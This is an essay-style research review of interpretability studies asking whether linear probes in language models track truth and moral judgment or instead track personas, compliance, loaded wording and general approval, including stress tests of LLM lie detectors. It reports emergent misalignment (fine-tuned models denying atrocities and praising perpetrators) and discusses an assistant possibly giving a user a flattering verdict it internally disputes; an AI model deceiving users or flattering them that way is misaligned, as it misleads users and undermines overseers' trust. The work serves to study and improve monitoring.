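Language models learn from text that contains many falsehoods, so it isn't obvious how they represent truth. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) propose in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that models do this by grouping speakers. Encyclopedias and scientific articles, for example, are both usually right, and both have a formal tone and cite sources. A model that groups them together can represent an encyclopedia's claims as likely to be true even on a topic it has only seen in scientific articles. If this is right, a probe for truth may instead detect which type of speaker is talking.

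To test this, Joshi and colleagues asked Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, the questions in TruthfulQA. A probe given only the question, before the model answered, could predict whether the answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65 per cent, well above guessing. The score was highest for questions about history, at 80 per cent, but only 55 per cent for questions about stereotypes.

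Fine-tuning on true answers also raised the share of truthful answers to unrelated questions from 39 to 74 per cent, and fine-tuning on false answers cut it to 10 per cent. On a second set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the share only from 54 to 59 per cent, which is within the margin of error, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 31 per cent.

The most direct test used tiny models trained on invented arithmetic. Each equation had one of four fictitious authors, who could be right or wrong about what an operator meant. In one version, two authors were right about every operator and the other two were always wrong. A probe could then predict whether the model would answer correctly, even for operators left out of the probe's training. In the other version, each author was right about a different quarter of the operators, so no author was reliable overall.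 Probes did worse in this version, and their results varied widely.

Joshi and colleagues didn't test moral questions, which probably fall somewhere between the two versions. People who agree about lying often disagree about eating meat, but political and religious groups hold recognisable sets of views. A model could therefore learn several types of moral speaker, none of them reliable on every question.

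Mahadik and Skapars (2026) built probes on a similar idea in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* They had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They averaged the activations for each character and ran PCA on the averages. The first direction separated the honest characters from the deceptive ones, and the default assistant fell near the honest group.

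They then described each new reply by its position along the first three directions and trained probes on those three numbers instead of the full activation. These probes usually transferred better to other deception data sets, though some did worse on the data set they were trained on. Probes for sycophancy, built from characters such as a flatterer and a critic, also transferred better. The study used only small Llama models and no moral items. The method is risky for a moral probe because the three numbers describe which character is speaking, which a probe for the default assistant's verdict should ignore.

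*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) offers only limited reassurance about role-played characters. It found a direction for the assistant's voice in OLMo-3 that was almost at right angles to the directions for various moral themes, with an average absolute cosine of 0.085 (0 means a right angle). But the voice direction overlapped more with the moral directions taken together, and those directions came from moral content rather than verdicts. Playing a character may also change much more than the model's voice.

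### Does a model that plays Darwin believe him?

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether role-play changes what a model represents as true. They chose ten historical figures, including Darwin, Marie Curie and Richard Nixon, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each persona, they collected 120 false statements the person would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and matched them with 120 false statements on related topics that the person would have rejected. A probe that reads only truth should give the two sets similar scores.

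They induced the personas in four ways:

- A system prompt, which sets up the model's role before the conversation, described the character's identity, era, style and knowledge.
- Up to 32 biographical questions and answers hinted at the character without giving a name.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training (OCT) trained the model to prefer replies that fitted a short description of the character's outlook, then trained it further on the character's descriptions of himself or herself.

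Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as the character every time with the system prompt and 98 per cent of the time after ordinary fine-tuning. The biographical hints succeeded about half the time.

The probes had learned from 1,600 plain factual statements, half of them true. Sturgeon and colleagues put each test statement in the user's turn and read the activation at its last token. To compare models, they rescaled the raw score $s$ so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1:

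$$c = \frac{s - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}{\bar{s}_{\text{true}} - \bar{s}_{\text{false}}}$$

The lift is the rise in this score for false statements. On Llama, fine-tuning on a character's answers raised the score of falsehoods the character believed by only 0.05, to 0.43. True statements the character would have accepted scored 0.86, so the model still represented the two kinds of statement quite differently.

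OCT had a larger effect, +0.124 at layer 30 and +0.201 at layer 56. Both figures are net of the change in the matched falsehoods, so they aren't exactly comparable with the +0.05. The layer 56 figure deserves more weight because, at layers 24 to 30, probes trained on plain text fell to chance at telling truths from falsehoods in chat format.

The other measure, the protection gap, compares how the two sets of falsehoods changed:

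$$\text{gap} = \Delta_{\text{believed}} - \Delta_{\text{rejected}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in the probe's score when the persona is introduced. At layer 56, the gap was +0.86 for system prompts, +0.46 for biographical hints, +0.93 for fine-tuning and +0.56 for OCT. The gap was positive for all 15 personas, except one under OCT.

Role-play therefore looks shallow if we go by the lift and substantial if we go by the gap, because a gap can appear without any falsehood becoming more believable. At layer 30, for example, the system prompt lowered the average score by 0.91 for falsehoods the persona believed and by 1.88 for those it rejected, a gap of 0.97. Neutral truths fell by 2.38, more than obvious falsehoods did, so the general drop can hardly mean that the model had stopped believing things.

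The results also depend on scale. The gaps are in raw probe scores, while the lift is in units of the distance between truth and falsehood. When Sturgeon and colleagues retrained the probe on each fine-tuned model and rescaled its scores, the gap for ordinary fine-tuning at layer 56 was −0.029, so the protection disappeared.

The particular character explains only part of the gap on Llama. In one comparison, hints from the character's own biography produced a gap of 0.88, hints from other personas' biographies produced 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia facts produced about 0.33. Much of the effect may come from the context being old-fashioned or just longer. On Qwen 3 8B, only the matching biography produced a positive gap.

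Another result bears directly on whether a probe confuses truth with an ascribed view. A separate probe distinguished the two sets of falsehoods with 95.2 per cent accuracy, and its direction was almost exactly at right angles to the truth probe's. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that "what this persona would endorse" and "what is true" are different properties inside the model. They may be right, but a probe could separate the two sets without representing anyone's opinion, because one consists of superseded theories and popular errors while the other includes invented historical claims.

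The models' behaviour mostly supports the shallow reading. Sturgeon and colleagues had each model assert one of its character's false beliefs, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama defended the false beliefs only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for true statements, and it often backed down while still in character. After OCT, it defended the false beliefs 62 per cent of the time.

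### Atrocities and ordinary morals

For comparison, Sturgeon and colleagues studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad misbehaviour. Their main examples were models trained on bad medical advice. The Llama version gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions only 6 per cent of the time, but falsehoods about historical evil rose by 0.28 on the truth scale. The model defended its false statements 56 per cent of the time and reasoned consistently from them 82 per cent of the time.

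The lift varied a great deal by subject:

| False statements | Qwen 2.5 14B | Qwen 3 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denying atrocities | +0.41 | +0.16 | +0.29 |
| Praising people responsible for atrocities | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.27 |
| Endorsing betrayal | +0.07 | −0.07 | +0.13 |
| Endorsing violence | +0.16 | +0.09 | +0.03 |
| Rejecting basic moral claims | +0.18 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Basic factual errors | +0.08 | −0.02 | +0.01 |

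In all three models, the two largest shifts were on the content closest to morality. Only the praise is plainly evaluative, since denying that a massacre happened is a factual error, however repugnant. Llama shifted much less on explicit moral claims, such as "Torturing animals for entertainment is morally acceptable", so the training apparently didn't reverse its moral views in general.

These readings also come from a truth probe, and the same language model wrote the evaluative statements and labeled some of them false. A moral probe might have given different readings.

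Emergent misalignment also complicates the idea of a model's own verdict. A model playing Darwin can return to its usual assistant character, but in emergent misalignment the training changed the assistant itself. If the altered assistant praised a dictator every time someone asked, the praise would be its own verdict under the behavioural definition, and a probe that matched it would be correct. An assistant that misbehaves 6 per cent of the time probably has no such consistent answer.

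### Lie detectors and conspiracy theorists

Role-play also makes it harder to define a lie. A model that plays a conspiracy theorist and denies the Moon landing stays in character, but the user still reads a falsehood. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) therefore measure lies against the default assistant's belief. They asked each question five times with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and discarded the question if the assistant disagreed with the facts.

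They used 15 personas whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the *Star Trek* universe. Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B each answered 1,486 questions twice, once as the assistant and once in character, for a total of 8,916 responses.

A probe could separate these responses without detecting truth, because every true answer followed the assistant's prompt and every false one followed a persona's. The shared-persona test removes this difference by placing both answers after the same persona prompt. For example, "The Moon landing was real" and "The Moon landing was faked" both appear as replies from the conspiracy theorist, and the probe has to rank the first as more truthful.

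To find out what else the probes might be reading, the researchers built three tests in which a confounder favours the false answer:

- In the likelihood test, the model sees a game that awards points for wrong answers, with many examples of wrong answers, so another wrong answer becomes the more likely continuation.
- In the persona-belief test, the model plays Nora, who privately believes that 7 × 6 is 13, and the prompt says that her reply may or may not agree with this belief.
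- In the compliance test, the prompt demands an answer in square brackets, and the model's reply to 7 + 6 is either "(13)" or "[11]".

The Llama results include some striking reversals. All figures are AUROCs, so 1 means the probe ranks every true answer above every false one, and 0 means it ranks every false answer above every true one.

| Probe's training data | Separate prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
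|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain factual statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| Factual statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Paired true and false replies (DolusChat) | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
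| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The "Did you lie?" probe seemed to work well until both answers had the same persona prompt. It then ranked most false answers above true ones. In the compliance test, all five of the older probes in the table usually gave a better score to a wrong sum in the right brackets than to a correct sum in the wrong brackets. This fits Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that their ethics probe may have tracked which answer counted as correct behaviour.

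The new probe is still linear. Its training data starts with true and false statements about cities and Spanish words, along with their negations, all in chat format. The main addition is a set of questions about chemical symbols, with system prompts that require the wrong answer. For example, the prompt is "No matter the question, always answer with No", and the question is whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data includes both "Yes" and "No" replies, with "Yes" labeled as honest. A probe that relies on compliance or likelihood would get these examples wrong, so training on them discourages reliance on either.

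In comparisons between versions, using the same kind of questions about cities and Spanish words, without the chemistry, raised the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975 and the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000. As the researchers say, the perfect scores on likelihood and compliance are unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove those confounders. The persona-belief result is more impressive, since none of the training examples described anyone's private belief.

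The results on the Gemma models are a reason for caution. The probe trained on facts in chat format scored 0.791 on the persona-belief test with Llama, 0.000 with Gemma 3 and 1.000 with Gemma 4. With the same training data, the probe's output always matched Nora's view in one Gemma model and never did in the other. The "Did you lie?" probe passed all three confounder tests on Gemma 4 with scores of at least 0.990, but it scored only 0.171 on the shared-persona test, so some other confounder must be affecting it.

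The new probe never averaged below 0.900 on either persona test, but it did worse on fictional worlds. It scored 0.693 for a British wizard on Gemma 3 with a shared persona. The researchers suggest that models may have learned facts about well-documented fictional worlds in close connection with facts about the real one.

As with TruthfulQA, even a perfect score could reflect educated opinion, because the researchers kept only questions on which the default assistant was right.

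### Why the two studies can differ

Sturgeon and colleagues found that role-play barely changes the representation of truth, while von Klinski and colleagues found that many probes fail under role-play. Both findings can be true, because a probe can fail while the model's representation of truth is intact if the probe was reading something else. The success of the new probe suggests that the information was present even when other probes failed.

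The studies also compare different things. Sturgeon and colleagues mainly compare falsehoods the persona would believe with falsehoods it would not. The lie-detector study compares truths with falsehoods. Suppose true statements score about 0.86 and the persona's false beliefs rise from 0.38 to 0.43. A probe could still rank every truth above every falsehood, with an AUROC of 1.

Who produces the statement may also matter. In the study of historical personas, the false statement appears in the user's turn, so the model only has to read it. In the other study, it appears as the model's own reply, and with separate prompts the model did generate it. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that a model might never assert a statement that a researcher gives it. But Sturgeon and colleagues also placed statements in the assistant's turn, and their results changed little, so the turn alone is unlikely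 to explain the difference.

The choice of token has a clearer effect. The probe trained on plain factual statements scored 0.628 with separate prompts when it read the last token of the answer, and 0.900 when it was trained and tested on the end-of-turn marker, which is the same for every answer and has little meaning of its own. Layer depth may matter too. This probe read layer 18 of Llama 3.3 70B, while Sturgeon and colleagues found that a similar probe worked in chat format at layer 56 but not at layers 24 to 30.

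### Personas and moral answers

Personas change what models say about morality. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) had 15 models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different characters. The questionnaire has 30 items about matters such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each rated from 0 to 5. Each model answered every item ten times per character.

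Moral susceptibility is the standard deviation of the average ratings across characters, averaged over the 30 items. It ranged from about 0.66 to 1.04, so changing the character typically moved a rating by roughly one point. Moral robustness measures how consistently a model answers as one character. It varied far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, was about 33 times as robust as the least consistent ones.

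A "robust" model in this sense gives nearly the same answer each time it plays Lucien, but that answer may be very different from the default assistant's. Across the 15 models, robustness and susceptibility were almost unrelated. Costa and colleagues infer that later training mostly determines robustness and the original training on text mostly determines susceptibility. That is plausible, but they base it on comparisons between model families, not on experiments that varied the training.

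The direction in which an assigned persona shifts moral judgments depends on the model. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) compared how models judge a person who describes a moral dilemma. Assigned personas made GPT-4o blame this narrator more, but made LLaMA-4-Maverick and Qwen3-235B blame the narrator less. Models asked to imagine being one of the people in the dilemma tended to shift blame to the other side.

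Even a role that seems morally relevant doesn't have a uniform effect. In *User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (2026), prompts involving a judge often produced more permissive ratings than average, and prompts involving a debt collector often produced harsher ones. But with the judge prompt, GPT-4.1-mini rated breaking the law near the top of the wrongness scale, while Gemini rated it much lower and less consistently. Gemini also refused to answer relatively often with the judge prompt.

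These studies looked only at models' answers. A model could still represent its usual verdict internally while writing a character's verdict. Most of the evidence on factual questions suggests that models do this when they play Darwin and state his beliefs about science.

### Moral activations under a persona

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) trained moral probes on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Their dataset had 8,000 first-person actions, 400 of them used only for testing, in pairs such as honestly calling in sick and lying about being sick to avoid a shift. The model had no persona while they trained the probes. Without changing the probes, they then gave the model a one-line prompt, either "Respond as an American liberal Democrat" or "Respond as an American conservative Republican".

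On ordinary actions, the probes were about 99 per cent accurate without a persona and stayed accurate with a liberal or conservative one. On contested actions, their output changed with the persona. The researchers wrote 300 such actions on 30 topics, including abortion, gun ownership and labour unions, in opposing pairs that liberals and conservatives should judge differently. For actions that conservatives usually approve of, the median probability of "acceptable" was between 3 and 21 per cent under the liberal persona and between 67 and 97 per cent under the conservative one. These ranges cover three types of probe, including one built from hand-picked words such as "moral" and "wicked", so the result doesn't depend on a single way of training.

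Without a persona, the probes already rated nearly all the actions that liberals usually approve of as acceptable, so the liberal persona made little difference. The conservative persona moved these ratings towards "unacceptable". The model also tended to endorse liberal positions when it answered without a persona. A researcher who tested only the liberal persona might therefore conclude that role-play did not affect the probes, when the persona and the default assistant agreed.

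The persona changed how the model's concepts related to one another. Without one, how liberal a word seemed was almost uncorrelated with how good it seemed (0.02). Under the liberal persona, "liberal" correlated with "good" at 0.75, and under the conservative persona, "conservative" correlated with "good" at 0.79. This helps explain why the near-right angle in OLMo-3 offers little protection. A persona can rearrange the representations that a moral probe relies on without moving them along a single direction for the assistant's voice.

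Contested factual claims also shifted, which seems to conflict with the small changes that Sturgeon and colleagues found. The subject matter differed, since present-day speakers disagree about election fraud but not about the luminiferous aether. The probes also read from different positions. Kozlowski and colleagues used the final token of the prompt, just before the model responds, where they found the largest persona effects. In a related analysis, averaging over all tokens outside the system prompt roughly halved the differences between personas.

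The choice of token also makes the moral result ambiguous. By the end of the prompt, the model may be preparing its answer, so the probe could be reading what the character is about to say. It could also be reading a view the model ascribes to conservatives, or the model's own moral judgment, if that changes while it plays the role. All three would produce the same scores here, because the prompt names the group and asks the model to speak as a member of it.

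The result suggests that such a probe would rate the white lie acceptable, as Lucien does, but still rate the peanut cookies wrong. Its rating of the white lie would be a mistake if the model's own verdict is the default assistant's, but perhaps not if it is whatever state currently drives the model's judgments. Kozlowski and colleagues showed that the rearranged concepts affect behaviour. When they pushed activations along one concept, the model's ratings on others changed roughly as the current persona's arrangement predicted. But they didn't edit the moral probe's own direction, so it is unclear whether the state it reads drives the character's verdicts or only accompanies them.

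## Moral wording and general approval

Besides picking up someone else's moral view, such as the public's, Ruth's or Lucien's, a probe may respond to words that tend to appear in descriptions of wrongdoing. It may also respond to approval and disapproval of any kind, so that a theft, a rude remark and a badly trimmed hedge all get the same score.

### Loaded words

Simple moral test sets make it easy for a probe to rely on vocabulary. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". The probes reached 96 per cent accuracy on a small model early in its training. A classifier given only which words appeared in each sentence, with no language model, reached 86 per cent. Vocabulary alone could therefore explain most of the probes' success.

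Reblitz-Richardson also wrote 200 pairs that keep the verb and make a milder change elsewhere in the sentence. "She lied to her parents to protect her younger brother today" becomes worse when "humiliate" replaces "protect". In another pair, a man gives his last loaf of bread to either a hungry stranger or a wealthy one. The four types of pair varied the motive, the target, the consequence or the roles. Probes trained on three types and tested on the fourth averaged 84.8 per cent. The word-based classifier fell to 59.8 per cent on the same test, because the types share almost none of the words that distinguish the two versions in a pair.

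This rules out a memorised list of words, but the probes could still be detecting general pleasantness. In these pairs, "protect" and "safe" mark better acts, while "humiliate" and "hurt" mark worse ones, and a model may well represent the first two as similarly pleasant. "Hungry" is evidence against this explanation, because it is an unpleasant word that marks the better act, and the probes scored at least 80 per cent on every type. They probably combine words in context, but they could still be detecting whether a sentence describes something good, by whatever standard.

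Reblitz-Richardson leaves a similar question open in a study of six moral themes, such as care and loyalty. The probe directions for these themes had an average cosine similarity of 0.26 with one another, compared with 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts. The moral directions therefore share something, but it could be emotional charge rather than morality.

### Moral pairs and other norms

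Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, compared moral judgments with judgments by other standards. A prompt such as "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally" invites a completion like "justified" or "wrong". A component that changes the completion might be reacting to the moral subject matter, to any assessment of behaviour (whatever the standard), or merely to the word "morally". To separate these explanations, they wrote pairs of short phrases that differ by only one to three tokens:

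| Standard | Example (better / worse) | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting / mocking a crying child at the playground | 80 |
| Prudence | Inspecting / forgetting the tent before the first camping trip | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting / avoiding the host when you arrive at a party | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming / hacking the hedges in front of a historic mansion | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying / trusting a surprising statistic before citing it | 24 |
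| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain / severe drought | 40 |

Five people rated 242 candidate pairs without knowing which category each belonged to. The researchers kept a pair if at least four raters agreed on which version was better and on whether the standard was moral, non-moral or absent, and if its moral ratings fitted its category. This left 227 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average moral rating was 2.8 for the moral pairs and 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

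The 14 models were seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each with and without instruction tuning. In the main tests, two fixed sentences came before each phrase, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tire bad. Either "is morally" or just "is" followed the phrase. The researchers added the probabilities of 14 approving next words, such as "acceptable" and "good", and subtracted those of 14 disapproving ones to get a score. The difference in score between the two versions of a phrase measures how strongly the model prefers the better one.

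### Copying activity between prompts

Attention heads carry information between tokens. To measure the effect of every head in a model, Liga and colleagues ran the model on the worse phrase but replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on the better phrase. If this raised the score for mocking the child from −0.3 to −0.1, for example, the head's effect on that pair would be 0.2.

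Comparing these effects directly turned out to be misleading. In the smallest Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had significantly larger effects on moral pairs than on neutral ones about matters such as the weather. But this was true of nearly every head because the average effect was 2.25 times as large on the moral pairs. When the researchers compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the average effects were almost equal. They therefore calculated each head's share of the total effect on a pair:

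$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'}|e_{ih'}|}$$

Here $e_{ih}$ is the effect of head $h$ on pair $i$, and the sum covers all the heads in the model. If the absolute values of all the heads' effects on that pair add up to 2, the head with an effect of 0.2 has a share of 0.1.

For each model, the researchers used an older set of 73 moral and 32 neutral pairs to pick the ten heads that a simple search would label as moral. They then tested these heads on the new pairs and divided the heads' average share on moral pairs by their average share on pairs about other norms. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the heads specialise in morality.

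The pooled ratio was 1.00 with the word "morally" (97.5 per cent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). Both intervals fall between 0.8 and 1.25, the range the researchers had chosen in advance as showing no meaningful specialisation. Without the two opening sentences, the ratio with "morally" rose to 1.12, but the ratio with "socially" was 1.08, so this small increase depended little on a moral word.

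The heads also respond to more than the word "morally", since they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads when the prompt left it out. Replacing their outputs with average values reduced the models' preference on moral pairs by a median of 23 per cent with the word and 18 per cent without it. On the other norms, the reductions were 28 and 21 per cent.

Liga and colleagues repeated the removal on 400 everyday scenarios from ETHICS, whose labels record what crowdworkers agreed on. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in scores between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios by 37 to 39 per cent, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads. Much of the difference in a standard moral data set therefore depends on heads that play the same role for etiquette and hedges. The remaining 60 per cent or so isn't necessarily specific to morality, because other general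 heads may account for it.

These heads may contribute even when no one's conduct is at issue. The researchers added pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on pairs about norms. With it, their share was about halfway between the share for norms and the share for descriptions of things. "Evaluation circuit", one of the researchers' names for the group, seems more accurate than "moral circuit".

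The result is less clear when models don't answer with evaluative words. When the models chose between two phrases labelled A and B, only six or seven of the 14 were affected more by removing the ten heads than by removing any of the random sets.

### One direction for many verdicts

Another of the study's experiments is more directly relevant to linear probes, which read directions rather than heads. Liga and colleagues computed a direction by averaging the difference between the activations for the better and worse versions of the non-moral norm pairs. In all 14 models, adding this direction to the activation at the last token raised the models' evaluations of moral phrases, as well as of phrases about other norms and purely descriptive phrases.

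A second direction, calculated from the moral pairs alone, had a cosine of between 0.72 and 0.94 with the first, where 1 would mean the two were identical. A probe built from the moral pairs would therefore have measured largely the same thing as one built from pairs about tents, party hosts and hedges.

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that moral value can affect even a model's judgments of grammar. They took 17 acts ranging from very immoral to very moral and wrote four versions of each with different numbers of grammatical errors. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but the correlation was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", which has no errors.

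Prices showed a similar effect. Cho and colleagues added an ordinary object to each scene, such as a watch on a nurse's wrist during a kidney donation, and asked models to rate its economic value. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated at 0.73 with the morality of the act and only 0.24 with the object's price. Some newer commercial models also showed the effect on prices, though not on grammar. For GPT-5.4 nano, the correlations were 0.46 with morality and 0.60 with price.

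The influence ran mostly one way, since grammatical errors and prices hardly affected the same Qwen model's moral ratings, which correlated at 0.97 with people's. This is some reassurance that a moral probe won't score an act as wrong because the sentence describing it contains a grammatical error. It is less reassuring about etiquette or prudence, which Cho and colleagues didn't test and which apply to the same acts as morality.

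Reversing each activation's component along the moral direction raised the correlation between Qwen's value ratings and real prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the most effective layer. The moral direction had therefore been interfering with a judgment unrelated to morality. A direction can predict moral ratings well and still affect other kinds of evaluation.

### Features that follow the last word

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to approximate a model's activations as weighted sums of a few "features" chosen from a set of thousands, called a dictionary. Researchers often name a feature after the texts that activate it. Liga and colleagues searched 14 dictionaries for features that responded more to moral pairs than to neutral ones, and found between 37 and 222 in each.

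The moral prompts in this search had all ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones had ended in "is typically". To see which difference mattered, the researchers swapped the endings in one Llama model and measured the average activation of 91 of these features:

| Phrase | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

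The features responded mostly to the word "morally" at the end of a phrase. On the new pairs, the features in every dictionary were 70 to 99 per cent as active for descriptive phrases as for moral ones when both ended in "morally". They responded nearly as strongly to the nonsensical "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" as to a phrase about mocking a child. With the word removed, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of its previous level.

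Ending the sentence with "ethically" produced about four fifths as much activation as ending it with "morally", and "socially" produced about half as much. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" instead had hardly any effect, because the researchers measured the features at the last token, which was then "is".

Moral wording is most likely to confound a probe that separates moral text from neutral text. If acceptable and unacceptable items all end in "morally", a probe can't use the word to distinguish them. It can use the word when wording varies with the verdict, as it might in a collection of forum posts where people write "morally" mainly when they are complaining.

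The dictionaries may have missed other moral features. Their approximations captured very little of the difference between the two versions of a pair, so a feature's absence from a dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Including "morally" in the prompt also did more than activate word detectors. With the word included, 12 of the 14 dictionaries had more features separating moral pairs from other norms than separating one kind of norm from another, compared with only three without it.

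Adding the cue "morally" also made the verdict form later in the model. Half of a model's preference had reached the last token by about 53 per cent of the way through the layers without the word, and by about 67 per cent with it. A probe reading a layer between those points might catch most of the verdict when the word is absent but miss much of it when the word is present.

Words that describe a scene may have similar effects. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which neurons were most active on 54 moral prompts and labelled those neurons with automatically generated descriptions. In 15 versions of the trolley problem, where one death would prevent five, they changed only the mechanism for diverting the trolley. Some of the most active neurons had labels related to that mechanism rather than to ethics. Dasdan, Shah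 and colleagues hypothesize that a prompt's vocabulary may determine which features lead the model's moral reasoning. However, they didn't edit any activations, and a neuron for levers may be active just because the prompt mentions a lever.

### Separable moral foundations

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to suggest the opposite. The study also examined 14 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. It looked for separate directions for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, the five "foundations" into which one psychological theory divides morality. As a control, it used acts that break social norms but are not immoral.

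Each category had about 200 short scenarios. The direction for care, for example, was the average of the activations for the care scenarios minus the average for the social-norm scenarios. This is a stricter comparison than moral against neutral text, because the subtraction cancels any response that is equally strong for every broken rule.

Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the seven models without instruction tuning, all five directions separated the relevant posts from the baseline. The averages differed by roughly 0.2 to 0.7 standard deviations. The AUROC was above 0.55 in every case, but its median was only 0.61 for authority, the easiest foundation to separate, and 0.56 for loyalty, the hardest. Each figure comes from the layer with the largest separation in the expected direction, so it probably overstates the separation.

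The separation wasn't complete. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, fairness partly overlapped with social norms, and in all 14 models loyalty and authority were close together. Yu and colleagues found that the moral scenarios as a group were not more negative in tone than the control. However, the authority scenarios were the most negative and the loyalty scenarios the most positive, and these foundations also had the strongest and weakest separation, respectively. Five foundations are too few to tell whether tone contributed.

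In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, pushing activations along a foundation's direction also changed the model's scores for that foundation on a moral questionnaire, roughly in proportion to the push.

### Readable without driving the verdict

These results are compatible with a shared evaluation circuit, as Liga and colleagues say. Yu and colleagues found that models represent what kind of norm an act concerns, and Liga and colleagues found that models mostly use the same components to evaluate an act, whatever the kind of norm.

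Liga and colleagues' own models also represented the standard. When given five worked examples and then a phrase followed by "is a matter of", the models ranked the raters' standard first among the five 81 to 92 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. A classifier identified the standard from the output of the ten evaluation heads with 83 per cent accuracy. It did equally well with ten random heads, so the information seems to be spread across many heads.

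The classifier detected more than topics. The researchers wrote pairs of situations that differed only in who would suffer, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt or without fastening your own. A classifier trained on the main pairs picked out the moral case 90 per cent of the time.

A probe can read information that doesn't affect the model's verdict. Suppose, as a toy example, that activations have two entries. The first is +1 for a good act and −1 for a bad one, and the second is +1 if the standard is moral and −1 if it isn't. Mocking the child gives (−1, +1) and hacking the hedge gives (−1, −1). If the model's verdict depends only on the first entry, deleting the second changes no verdict, but a probe of the second would still identify the standard perfectly.

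The second entry seems to matter a little in real models. In the eight smallest models, Liga and colleagues estimated a direction for words such as "morality" and removed it from the activations. In seven of them, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11 per cent and had a smaller effect, or none, on other pairs. The questionnaire result doesn't conflict with this, because pushing along a direction shows that it can change an answer, while removing it is a better test of how much the model normally relies on it.

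### Acceptable by what standard, and to whom?

The toy example also shows why a moral probe may learn general approval. If every training item is moral, the second entry is always +1 and can't help separate acceptable acts from unacceptable ones, so training puts all the useful weight on the first entry. A probe for "wrong" with weights (−3, 0) gives both mocking the child and hacking the hedge a score of 0.95. Its accuracy on a moral test set would still be perfect, because the set contains no non-moral items like the hedge.

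The distinction matters even if nobody uses the probe on hedges, because an act can be good by one standard and bad by another. Praising a friend's poor paintings is good manners, but the default assistant in the earlier example calls it a small wrong. A probe that reads overall approval might rate the lie acceptable because it is polite, and could give telling the truth a worse score because it is rude. Most easy moral items don't reveal this problem because the standards agree on them. For example, baking peanuts into an allergic friend's cookies is morally wrong, and it is also bad manners and bad cooking.

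Even if a probe reads a specifically moral evaluation, we still don't know whose evaluation it is. A direction for approval could represent Ruth's or Lucien's approval as easily as the assistant's, and Kozlowski and colleagues found that a one-line persona could change what a model internally associated with "good". Liga and colleagues' study design doesn't tie the evaluation circuit to the assistant either. Half of their models had no instruction tuning, and the other half received plain text to complete instead of a user's question. The verdicts they measured may have been those of a plausible author of the sentence.

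## What a disagreement between probe and answer shows

Suppose the default assistant tells the user that lying about the friend's paintings was fine, while a moral probe gives the lie a score of 0.90 for "wrong". It is tempting to conclude that the model really thinks the lie was wrong and said otherwise to please the user. That is possible, but other explanations fit the same two readings:

- The probe may be reading another source, such as Ruth's view that every lie is wrong.
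- The probe may read the right source and simply make a mistake on this item.
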